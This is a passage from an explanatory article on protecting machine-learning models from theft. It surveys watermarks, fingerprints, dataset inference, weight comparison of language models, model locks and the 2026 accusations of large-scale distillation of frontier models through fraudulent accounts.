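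Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits this way, and the marked network got 7.97% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. They say the mark did not reduce accuracy because a large network has many settings of its weights that do the task about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also carries the mark. When they instead embedded the mark by directly changing the weights of a finished network, without also training on the task, the error had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit was correct.

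All 256 bits of the mark were still correct after further training on the same images or on a different collection. They also stayed correct when Uchida and colleagues pruned the layer by setting the smallest 65% of its weights to zero, but two were wrong at 80%. The number of bits an owner can embed is limited, because fitting more bits than there are averaged weights raises either the error or the penalty.

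If the owner chose the key before seeing the suspect model, a match on all 256 bits is overwhelming evidence. An unrelated model has a one-in-two chance of matching each bit, so its chance of matching all of them is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷. Uchida and colleagues also suggested using the string as a user-specific mark. However, the owner needs white-box access to the suspect model to read the string.

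### Trigger sets

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built a watermark that the owner can check by querying a suspect model. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random class, such as "automobile", then trained a classifier on its ordinary data with two of these trigger images added to every batch. A model trained without the trigger images is unlikely to match their random labels, so a suspect model that gives the secret labels probably learned them from the owner.

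The marked classifiers gave the secret label for every trigger. Unmarked classifiers gave it for 7.0% of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, roughly the rates expected from guessing among ten and a hundred classes. The mark hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images, which went from 93.42% to 93.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.01% to 73.67% on CIFAR-100.

Adi and colleagues then simulated a thief who fine-tunes the model on as much data, and for as long, as in the original training. They tried four kinds of fine-tuning, from adjusting only the last layer to replacing it and retraining the whole network. In all four, networks trained on the triggers from the start kept the mark at least as well as networks that learned them afterwards. Marks added afterwards weakened most on CIFAR-100, when the researchers replaced the last layer and retrained the whole network.

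A trigger set is good evidence only if the owner picked it before seeing the suspect model, because anyone can collect answers from a finished model and claim they are a secret trigger set. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a commitment in advance, ideally with a timestamp. This cryptographic record reveals nothing about the triggers but prevents the owner from swapping them later. Testing in public exposes the triggers, and a thief who has seen them can retrain the model to stop responding to them. To avoid this, the owner can show the triggers only to a trusted judge, embed several sets and reveal one at a time, or use a cryptographic protocol that proves the match without revealing them.

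Later designers tried to make the triggers harder to spot, since an API operator can easily notice a series of abstract pictures. ComMark's triggers are ordinary photographs that the owner has compressed, much as JPEG does, by discarding fine detail that people barely see. The owner trains the model to give one fixed label to any photograph compressed this way.

### How many matches are enough

A copy rarely gives every secret answer after someone has modified it, and an unrelated model gives a few by accident. The owner needs a threshold between the two. Suppose that they have 20 trigger inputs for a classifier with ten classes, and that an unrelated model has a 1-in-10 chance of matching each one. It will match two on average. The probability that it matches at least *k* out of *n* is

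P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

where *p* is the chance of a single match and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* inputs out of *n*. With *n* = 20 and *p* = 0.1, the probability of ten or more matches is 0.0000072, or about 7 in a million. The probability of eight or more is 0.00042, or about 4 in 10,000.

Either threshold looks safe for testing one model that the owner already suspects, but the looser one is less reliable for screening many. If an owner with no particular suspect screens 10,000 models from a public repository, they should expect about four false alarms at the looser threshold. If one of the 10,000 really is a copy and passes the test, it will be one of about five models that do, so each of the five is more likely to be a false alarm than the copy. At ten matches, the owner should expect 0.07 false alarms, and a model that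 passes is very probably the copy.

Raising the threshold also makes a stolen copy harder to catch. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the mark, so that the copy gives the secret answer to each trigger only half the time. The last column of the table shows how often the owner would catch it.

| Threshold | Chance that an unrelated model passes | Expected false alarms in 10,000 models | Chance of catching the weakened copy |
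| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 20 | 4 in 10,000 | 4 | 87% |
| 10 of 20 | 7 in a million | 0.07 | 59% |
| 30 of 100 | 2 in 100 million | 0.0002 | over 99.9% |

With 20 triggers, the owner has to choose between false alarms and missed copies. With 100, the number Adi and colleagues used, both risks almost disappear. This is one reason *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* treats the number of marks an owner can fit into a model as critical. Having more marks also helps an owner whose triggers have leaked.

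All these figures assume that matches are independent and happen by chance. The 1-in-10 rate fits the evidence. Adi and colleagues measured 7.0%, and an unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched 9.48% of the triggers in the ComMark tests. An unmarked CIFAR-100 model matched 1.03%, close to the 1 in 100 expected with 100 classes. Independence depends on how the owner assigns the labels. If the owner draws each label at random, as Adi and colleagues did, the matches are independent whatever the unrelated model does.

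That protection disappears if every trigger has the same label. An unrelated model may put all odd-looking inputs into one class. If that class happens to be the owner's, which has a 1-in-10 chance, the model matches all 20 triggers. Such models still match 10% of triggers on average, so the average would not reveal the problem, but the chance of a false accusation rises from 7 in a million to 1 in 10. An owner who uses a single label can check for this by running the triggers on many models known to be unrelated and setting the threshold from the results.

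### Fingerprints near the decision boundary

An owner who has already released a model, or no longer has its training data, can't add a watermark to it. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) designed *IPGuard* for such owners and for those who won't accept any loss of accuracy. They say that losing even one percentage point is intolerable in fields such as healthcare and finance, and that embedding just 20 watermark inputs can easily lower an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by half a point. IPGuard, whose basic test the first section described, doesn't change the model.

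Suitable inputs are hard to find. Independently trained classifiers agree on most inputs far from the boundary, which are easy to classify, so the labels of those inputs can't identify the owner's model. Inputs exactly on the boundary are also unsuitable, because a tiny change to the model can flip their labels. Cao and colleagues therefore look for inputs a short distance from the boundary. They start with an arbitrary input and move it towards the boundary in small steps, using the same kind of calculation that trains a network to adjust the input instead of the weights. Finding one input for an ImageNet classifier took about 76 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for an established method of making adversarial examples.

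Cao and colleagues altered their own classifiers in six ways that a thief might, using two methods each of fine-tuning, retraining and compression. The test flagged these altered copies but not the dozens of unrelated classifiers they had also collected. It needs only the label that the suspect model returns, not the probabilities, which many APIs withhold. Cao and colleagues regard a match as grounds for collecting more evidence and perhaps filing a lawsuit.

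### Testing for the owner's data

Every copy of a model, however the thief made it, retains some information about the data the original was trained on. Maini and colleagues turned this into a test called dataset inference, which checks whether the suspect model has learned from the owner's private training data. The test relies on a classifier's tendency to push its decision boundary away from its training examples, which leaves them slightly farther from the boundary than new examples. It has four steps.

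1. The owner takes some inputs from the private training set and some from outside it. On their own model, they measure how far each input has to move before the model changes its answer to each of the other classes.
2. They train a small statistical model to judge from these distances whether an input belonged to the training set.
3. They measure the same distances on the suspect model. With white-box access, they can calculate the shortest route to each class. With black-box access, they estimate the distances from the labels alone.
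4. They compare the scores of the private inputs with those of the others. If the gap is too large for chance, the owner claims theft. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

The effect on any single input is tiny, but Maini and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to show why the test still works. Each input consists of some numbers that indicate its class and *D* numbers of pure noise with variance σ². The classifier absorbs a little of the noise in each example it trains on, so training examples lie farther from the boundary than unseen ones by *D*σ² on average. Someone trying to tell whether one particular input was among the *m* training examples succeeds with probability 1 − Φ(−√(*D*/2*m*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls towards one half, the same as guessing, as the training set grows. An owner who combines the evidence over the whole set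 succeeds with probability 1 − Φ(−√*D*/(2√2)), which doesn't depend on *m*. With 900 noise values and 50,000 examples, the first probability is just above one half, and the second is below 1 by about one part in 10²⁶.

Real networks are not linear, but the test also worked on networks trained on four standard image collections, including ImageNet. Maini and colleagues could claim theft with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 of the private training examples. The suspect models included models fine-tuned from the original, extracted through its answers or trained on the stolen data. The test therefore shows that the owner's knowledge is in the suspect model, but not whether the thief took the model or the data.

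The weak point of dataset inference is its assumption that nobody else has data like the owner's. An experiment in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) split CIFAR-10 at random into two halves, one for the owner and one for an innocent developer. Dataset inference wrongly identified the developer's model as stolen, with high confidence, although the two training sets had no images in common. This could also happen to companies that buy data from the same vendor. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) finds the same problem in theory and in experiments, and limits the method to owners whose data is definitely unlike anyone else's. It also notes that owners of medical records may not be able to reveal even a few of them for the test.

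This objection seems decisive for classifiers of common objects, but much less so for a company with unusual data of its own. The false alarm is also worse than the accidental matches in a trigger test. Revealing more examples would not remove it, because the innocent model does respond to the owner's data as if it had been trained on it. Researchers have since applied dataset inference to language models, and *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) cites versions from 2024 and 2025. But much of the text that language models are trained on is public, which makes it harder to claim a distinctive training set.

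### Comparing the weights of two language models

Anyone who has the weights of both models can compare them directly, and for open models this is often possible. But a simple number-by-number comparison is easy to defeat, because the numbers inside a language model, like the filters in Uchida and colleagues' classifier, can be rearranged without affecting its answers. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies which disguises of this kind are possible and presents a comparison that undoes them. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences, published the paper in 2026.

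A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token in an embedding table. The table has a row for each token and a column for each of the model's internal dimensions, often several thousand. The selected rows then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, two weight matrices called Q (query) and K (key) determine how strongly each token attends to the ones before it.

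A thief can shuffle the columns of the embedding table, reverse the signs of some and multiply them all by a constant without changing the model's answers, as long as the later layers are changed to match. The thief can also rotate Q and K together in certain ways without affecting the attention. Zeng and colleagues argue that most other changes would alter what the model does, because of how it rescales numbers between layers and encodes each token's position. The method therefore has to cancel only shuffling, sign changes, rescaling and rotation.

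1. Take the tokens that appear in the vocabularies of both models, and keep only those rows of the two embedding tables.
2. Compare every column of the first table with every column of the second by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the columns point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways and about 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of columns that makes the total similarity as large as possible, ignoring signs. This is the linear assignment problem, the same puzzle as assigning workers to jobs at the greatest total benefit, and a standard algorithm solves it exactly. The pairing reveals the shuffle, and the sign of each matched pair shows whether the thief reversed that column.
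4. Apply the same shuffle and signs to the owner's Q and K matrices in every layer, so that they line up with the suspect's.
5. Score the similarity of each aligned pair of matrices, and average the scores over all the layers.

The score in the fifth step has to ignore rotation. Zeng and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does not compare the matrices *X*₁ and *X*₂ themselves but the tables *K*₁ = *X*₁*X*₁ᵀ and *K*₂ = *X*₂*X*₂ᵀ. Each entry of such a table is the product of two rows, and measures how the rows relate to each other. A rotation *U* leaves the table as it was, since (*XU*)(*XU*)ᵀ = *XUU*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ. The score is

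CKA = HSIC(*K*₁, *K*₂) / √( HSIC(*K*₁, *K*₁) × HSIC(*K*₂, *K*₂) )

where HSIC measures how strongly the entries of two tables vary together, so that CKA resembles a correlation. The usual estimate of HSIC is too high for matrices of limited size, which gives unrelated models a spurious resemblance. Zeng and colleagues use a corrected version, and the correction matters a great deal. For fine-tuned models, it widened the gap between related and unrelated pairs from 18 standard deviations to 356.

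For the main test they assembled 150 pairs of real models. The 90 unrelated pairs came from ten independently trained models with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion, each compared with the other nine of its size. The 60 related pairs each consisted of a base model and a descendant, ten for each of six kinds of modification:

- supervised fine-tuning on example answers
- continued pretraining on up to 5.5 trillion tokens of new text
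- reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers
- extension to images, video or sound
- pruning, which here removed whole parts of the model
- upcycling, which builds a larger model out of copies of the original's parts

Similarity between unrelated models averaged 0.49% for the smaller models and 0.26% for the larger ones, and never exceeded 1.5%. Most descendants scored far higher, and all sixteen descendants of the LLaMA 2 models in a preliminary test scored above 96%. AWM separated the 60 related pairs from the 90 unrelated ones without error, while three earlier methods did worse on the same pairs. HuRef uses the weights to calculate terms that some disguises leave unchanged, and compares them. Intrinsic Fingerprint compares how widely the numbers in the attention matrices spread, and REEF compares the internal activity of the two models. In the table, AUC is the probability that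 a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one.

| Method | AUC | Related pairs identified when 1% of unrelated pairs may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 86.7% |
| Intrinsic Fingerprint | 0.957 | 75.0% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30.0% |

REEF's errors would be more dangerous for a developer under suspicion. It gave unrelated models an average similarity of over 40% and scored several pairs above 90%, including LLaMA and LLaMA 2, which Zeng and colleagues count as independently trained. HuRef mostly made the opposite error, failing to match models to their originals after heavy continued pretraining.

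A perfect result on 150 pairs leaves some uncertainty. The least similar related pair included a Llama 3 model that its developers had pruned to about 1 billion weights. Its similarity was roughly 4%, which is 12 standard deviations from the unrelated pairs. The most similar unrelated pair reached 1.5%, so the safe range for a threshold is narrow for heavily pruned models. Zero false alarms in 90 pairs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and those pairs involve only 20 models. The large gap for most pairs suggests that the true rate is far lower, but the experiment can't establish the low rate an owner would want before screening 10,000 models.

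An AWM comparison takes under 30 seconds on one ordinary graphics card and works with as few as 100 shared tokens. It requires no secret, so the owner, a journalist or a repository can run it. But it needs both sets of weights, and a company that hides a stolen model behind an API has no reason to hand over its weights.

### Language model fingerprints in 2025 and 2026

Several other recent methods also read the weights, but avoid the alignment step by comparing quantities that shuffling and rotation don't change. They usually compare a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of its main directions. Wang, Ma and colleagues compute them from products of attention matrices. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compute them from the feed-forward part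 of each layer, which processes each token separately. *SELF* (2025) combines singular values with eigenvalues, and its tests include an attacker who tries to make a copied model resemble an unrelated one.

In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), every weight-based method compared perfectly separated related from unrelated models before anyone modified them, but the methods differed afterwards. The paper's new method gives a score near 1 to a model derived from the original and near 0 to an unrelated one. Copies of the small language model GPT-2 scored at least 0.996 after quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, or after LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning and pruning lowered the score to 0.855 at worst.

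Researchers disagree about what some earlier fingerprints measure. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) continued training both the true descendants of a model and the descendants of a different model on the same new text. It found that earlier methods responded mostly to how similar the models' training text was, not to which model came from which. This would explain why REEF gives high scores to unrelated models, though AWM, which compares weights directly, doesn't show the same problem in its own tests. The paper instead tests for small, lasting biases left by the random numbers that a network starts from before any training. This test can tell apart two models with identical data and training schedules that began from different random numbers. *SeedPrints* uses the same idea and reports that the signal is already there early in training, when other fingerprints are unreliable.

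Progress has been slower on suspect models that owners can only query, which is where they need it most. Some black-box methods send general questions and look for a characteristic style or pattern of word choices. Others search for special prompts that make the owner's model, and ideally no other, give a particular answer. Zeng and colleagues consider both kinds fragile, because fine-tuning or merely changing the instructions an operator puts before every conversation can disrupt the answers. *CircuitPrint* tries to avoid this by basing the fingerprint on stable internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular computations, while still checking it with ordinary queries.

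The weight-based methods also fail completely against distillation. In *Training Leaves Traces*, distilled students agreed with their teacher more often than before, yet their ancestry score was about 0.002, because a student has its own weights. He and colleagues, however, describe their fingerprint as stable under "distillation-related modifications". The two findings may not conflict, because many models that developers call distilled are existing open models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers. Such a model inherits weights from the open model, but not from the stronger one.

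## The case for using both, and copying through a paid service

Access control no longer protects a model once someone has bypassed it, and a watermark helps only once the owner suspects a particular model. Some researchers therefore recommend using both. Lederer and colleagues rank access control above ownership verification, but still conclude that the two should be used together. In *ActiveGuard*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2021) also favour using both. They argue that a watermark can't keep unauthorised users out or track who the users are, and that a company selling licences needs to do both.

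A developer may also need different defences for different models. A lock could limit the damage if a private model leaks, but it makes no sense for an openly released one.

Adding a second defence to a model helps less if the two tend to fail together. Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of unlocking the model and a 30% chance of removing its watermark. If the two are independent, the thief defeats both 9% of the time. If the same technique defeats both, that rises to 30% and the second defence adds nothing. Fine-tuning could defeat both, since thieves use it to restore a locked model's accuracy and to remove watermarks.

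### Whether two mechanisms interfere

Both mechanisms usually involve adjusting the weights, so training for one can weaken the other. A lock can also obstruct a test of ownership. Suppose a model has a trigger-set watermark and a lock that requires a secret patch on every picture. If the owner queries a suspect model with a trigger image that lacks the patch, the lock corrupts the output whether or not the watermark is still there. The test works only if the owner or the thief's software adds the patch.

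*Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* measured similar conflicts, though not with locks. It paired ownership verification with two other protections: training that hides whether any one example was in the data, and training that hardens a model against adversarial examples. Several pairs conflicted, and no choice of settings kept both protections working well. The conflict with hardening might affect some locks too, because Yang and colleagues had to harden their device-bound patch in a similar way.

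Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, report a more encouraging result for a lock built on passport layers. They trained image classifiers with the lock alone and with the lock plus a trigger set, and averaged the accuracy over four image datasets. Adding the trigger set lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 72.02% to 71.94%, and that of AlexNet, an older network, from 67.64% to 67.33%. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the trigger set is as hard to remove from a locked model as from an ordinary one.

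### Identifying the customer who leaked a copy

A lock fails when a customer passes on the model together with its key, but a user-specific mark still shows whose copy leaked.

Customers can try to obscure their marks by combining their copies. If two of them average their weights, the bits on which their marks agree keep their full strength, while those that differ almost cancel out. DeepMarks, which writes a different string of bits into each copy, uses codes designed to reveal who colluded. For example, the owner could give three customers the marks 110, 101 and 011, and read a bit as 1 only if its signal is at full strength. A mixture of the copies marked 110 and 101 then reads as 100, and the other two pairs give 010 and 001. No customer was given any of these strings, and each can come from only one pair, so the owner learns which two customers colluded. Longer codes can cover more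 customers and larger groups.

ActiveGuard identifies customers when they log in. A classifier usually gives its top label with high confidence, even for an adversarial example, so low confidence levels almost never occur. Xue and colleagues use these levels to make credentials, which they call "fingerprints". Each credential is a picture crafted so that the model puts it in a chosen class with a chosen low confidence, such as 0.30, and is given to one customer. Ten classes and three confidence levels make 30 credentials, the number of customers in their tests.

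An extra layer at the end of the network checks the credential. If the credential is valid, the software reloads the model without the extra layer. Otherwise, the model gives random answers. On CIFAR-10, authorised users got 91.46% accuracy and everyone else got 10%, the same as guessing. Between one and ten of 10,000 forged credentials passed the check, so the service would also have to limit failed attempts.

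Anyone with the model file could presumably delete the extra layer. Xue and colleagues assume that the owner runs the model as an online service, and they put a watermark in the weights in case the file leaks. The watermark lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and the owner could still read it after 50 rounds of fine-tuning or pruning 90% of the weights. The credentials protect the service, and the watermark helps if somebody steals the file. But since there is only one watermark, it can't show who took the file.

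### One signature, many passports

CHIP combines a lock, proof of ownership and a way to trace leaks, and it gives each customer a separate copy. This is difficult because a passport scheme normally ties the proof of ownership to one passport, so an owner with a thousand customers would have to train a thousand models.

Xu, Cui and Chang solve this with a chameleon hash. An ordinary hash function turns any file into a short string, and it is practically impossible to find two files that give the same string. A chameleon hash has one exception, which is that whoever holds a secret key can find such pairs easily. The owner can therefore arrange that

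CH(*m*₀, *r*₀) = CH(*m*₁, *r*₁) = CH(*m*₂, *r*₂) = …

where *m*₀ is a digest of the owner's passport and *r*₀ is a number that encodes a copyright notice. The other *m*ⱼ are digests of the customers' passports, and the *r*ⱼ are certificates that the owner calculates with the secret key. All the pairs give the same hash, which serves as the model's signature.

1. The owner trains a master model so that its weights carry the signature, and keeps this model private.
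2. For each customer, the owner adjusts a copy of the passport and a small part of the passport layers together. The customer's copy then works with the new passport, which differs as much as possible from all the earlier ones.
3. The owner calculates a certificate that makes the new passport hash to the old signature.
4. If a copy leaks, the owner tries the customers' passports on it one by one. The passport that makes it work identifies the customer.

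Training the master ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes about 106 minutes at the speed that Xu, Cui and Chang measured, more than three times as long as training an unprotected model. Making five customer copies then takes about ten minutes and no training data. Each of five copies was about as accurate as the unprotected model, which scored 95.00%, when used with the right passport, but accuracy fell below 21% with another customer's passport. This drop depends on a direct link from the passport to the scale and shift that the layers compute. Without the link, one customer's passport gave 92.51% accuracy on another customer's copy.

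In a dispute, a judge checks that the passport makes the suspect model work, that the signature is in the weights, that the passport and certificate hash to the signature, and that the certificate decodes to a readable copyright notice. Customers can pass every check except the last, so they can't pose as the owner. The signature also survived fine-tuning on 30% of the original training data, with over 95% of its bits still correct. This supports the case for using both defences, because fine-tuning is also a natural way to attack the lock.

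CHIP's proof needs white-box access, because the judge has to insert the passport layers into the suspect model. Xu, Cui and Chang suggest the trigger set as an extra way to detect infringement, and it would help against a thief who keeps the model behind an API. The largest network they tested was ResNet-18, and predictions took about a third longer with the passport.

### When the thief has a paid account

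All these schemes protect the model file, but a thief doesn't need it for model extraction. The thief is a customer of the paid service, so the owner's server supplies the key or passport to the model for every query.

CHIP has a version for online services in which each customer's passport and certificate serve as a login. In a simulation, it accepted all 100 genuine logins and rejected all 300 forged ones. But it can't stop a customer with a paid account from training a student model on the service's answers, because that customer's login is genuine. A watermark in the weights doesn't help either, since the student has its own weights. Combining the lock and the watermark therefore gives no protection against extraction, and owners have to work on the answers or the accounts instead.

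### Answers that teach badly

An image classifier can return a probability for every class, and a student model learns much more from these probabilities than from the top label alone. Suppose the classifier's real output for a picture is cat 0.70, dog 0.25, truck 0.05. The owner could return cat 0.70, dog 0.05, truck 0.25 instead. A customer who only wants the label still gets "cat", but a student model trained on the altered probabilities learns that cats look more like trucks than dogs.

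Orekondy and co-workers published a method in 2020 for choosing the most harmful change to an answer. An answer *y* pushes the student's weights in the direction *G*ᵀ*y*, where *G* is a table of how strongly each weight affects each class. The owner looks for an altered answer *ỹ*, within a set distance *ε* of *y*, that makes the angle between *G*ᵀ*ỹ* and *G*ᵀ*y* as large as possible. Since the owner can't see the student, they calculate *G* on a stand-in model. A larger *ε* does more harm to both the student and honest customers who use the probabilities. A thief can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels alone, but then learns less from each query.

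A language model's answer is text, which leaves less room for such tricks. The model's step-by-step reasoning is the most useful material for training a student model, so developers restrict access to it. They can also give suspected distillers correct answers that show less of the method.

### Marks that pass into the copy

Another approach is to let the thief copy the model but make sure the copy carries a mark. An ordinary trigger set usually doesn't carry over, because the thief never sends the trigger images and so the copy never trains on the model's odd answers to them.

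DAWN, which Szyller and co-workers introduced in 2019, marks the service's answers. The service gives wrong labels for under 0.5% of each customer's queries, which it selects with a secret key. If the customer trains a student on the answers, the student learns the wrong labels. The owner later sends the same inputs to the suspect model and counts how many of the wrong labels it repeats. Because each customer gets different wrong answers, the owner can also tell whose account supplied the data. But honest customers receive wrong answers too, which is hard to accept in medicine, for example.

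Entangled Watermarks (Jia and co-workers, 2020) keeps a trigger set but changes how the model stores it. During training, an extra term in the error makes the network use the same internal features for trigger inputs and ordinary inputs. A student that imitates the ordinary answers then tends to learn the trigger responses as well. Jia and co-workers could claim ownership with 95% confidence from fewer than 100 queries, and the model lost an average of 0.81 points of accuracy or less. At that confidence level, one in 20 tests of unrelated models gives a false alarm, which is far too many for screening large numbers of models. An owner could get a stricter result by sending more queries.

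Both methods were first developed for small classifiers that return one label. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the text watermark, though Xu and colleagues class it separately from model watermarks because it was designed to show that a model wrote a particular passage. In one common design, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours words from one half. A 200-word text without the watermark should contain about 100 words from the favoured half, and would contain 140 or more by chance less than once in 100 million texts. A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weaker form of the same preference. In 2024 Sander and co-workers detected it in a model with open weights when only 5% of the training text came from the watermarked model. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests.

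This kind of mark is the most promising for extraction because it doesn't require the model to give wrong answers. A thief can weaken it by rewording the answers or mixing them with text from other sources, and the owner still has to wait for the copy to appear.

### Checking accounts and watching traffic

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used its own records to accuse three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the companies went through services that resell access.

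| Company | Exchanges | Abilities the queries targeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

These figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without any wrongdoing. A single prompt looks harmless too. According to Anthropic, the campaigns stood out because many coordinated accounts sent near-identical prompts about the same narrow ability. Anthropic linked the campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, clues in their infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same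 activity on their own platforms.

Anthropic said it had built detectors for distillation patterns and for coordinated accounts, and had begun sharing technical signs of the campaigns with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It had tightened the checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes fraudulent accounts used most. It was developing ways to make its answers less useful to distillers without making them worse for legitimate customers.

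Checking accounts only slows such campaigns, because the resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from other customers.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a service has two million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 19,760 honest ones, so nearly half of the flagged accounts would be honest. Looking for coordinated groups should reduce false alarms, because an honest customer is unlikely to share prompts, timing and payment details with hundreds of strangers.

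### What the US agencies recommended

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo on the issue and promised to share intelligence with developers, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the campaigns had run since at least late 2024. They recommended three steps to American developers.

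1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts and networks, for example by comparing how much a customer uses with what their subscription would suggest.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the campaign pays off less.
3. Share intelligence among developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models.

The second step has drawn the most criticism. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the alterations as shallower reasoning, different but correct routes to an answer, and changes of style. The agencies advise developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the suspected distiller, who could then work around them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every customer a developer wrongly suspects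 gets worse answers and can't find out.

The objection is strong because even a good detector can flag many honest customers. It is much stronger if developers degrade the answers than if the altered answers are still correct. The threat of altered answers could also deter distillers who can't tell which answers to trust. Kratsios made a similar argument in April, when he called distilled capabilities a fragile foundation. But the NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers already test the quality of answers to detect such measures.

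Sharing intelligence would fill a gap, because a campaign that spreads its queries over several developers looks smaller to each of them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models. Spreading the queries also dilutes any mark that a developer puts in its answers. If the 18 models contributed equally, each would supply under 6% of the distilled text, and a smaller share of the whole training set. However, developers are unsure what intelligence antitrust law allows them to share, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. It has also published an argument for sanctions, on the grounds that companies' technical defences have proved insufficient.

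### Replies from the accused and the critics

TechInformed reported that none of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when it published its story, and The Next Web got no comment from any of the six companies that the agencies named.

One Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did answer an earlier accusation by Kratsios that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic reply that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 supplied most of K3's training, but they don't rule out a last round of fine-tuning on its answers, which takes far less time. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new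 Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the list, but the agencies' account can't be right as it stands.

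The Chinese government rejects the accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called them unfounded and credited China's progress to its own efforts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, but object to its scale and to the evasion of the developers' terms.

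Critics outside China have also asked for evidence. The AI experts whom Shen cited called the claims against Moonshot "political" and "reckless", and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright argument concerns whether extraction is unlawful, not whether it happened. Others point to the developers' own conduct. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement affects how much sympathy Anthropic gets, but not whether its records are accurate. The main problem is that those records are private, so outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies.

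### Between reactive and proactive

Monitoring can be both reactive and proactive, because extraction involves two acts of misuse. The customer first collects answers in breach of the terms, and later releases or sells a model trained on them. Monitoring is reactive towards the collection, since the owner can only respond to queries that have already arrived. It can be proactive towards the release if the owner closes the accounts or alters the answers before the model is finished.

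The MiniMax campaign is an example of both. Anthropic noticed it while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But the campaign produced over 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't say how many came after the detection. Stopping an extraction halfway also achieves less than stopping a theft of weights halfway, because a thief can train a student model on half the answers they wanted, while part of a weights file is worth far less than the whole.

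Like ownership verification, monitoring depends on suspicion, but the owner of an online service has the evidence on their own servers and doesn't need access to the suspect model. An owner who has handed over the weights has no such records.

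## How misuse of a model comes to light

Lederer and colleagues rank ownership verification below access control because the owner must first suspect misuse. How serious that weakness is depends on how often owners suspect the right model. Known cases can't establish that rate because they exclude unnoticed misuse, but they do show what raises suspicion. In the best documented case, a developer spotted a name in a company's network traffic.

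### The Composer 2 case

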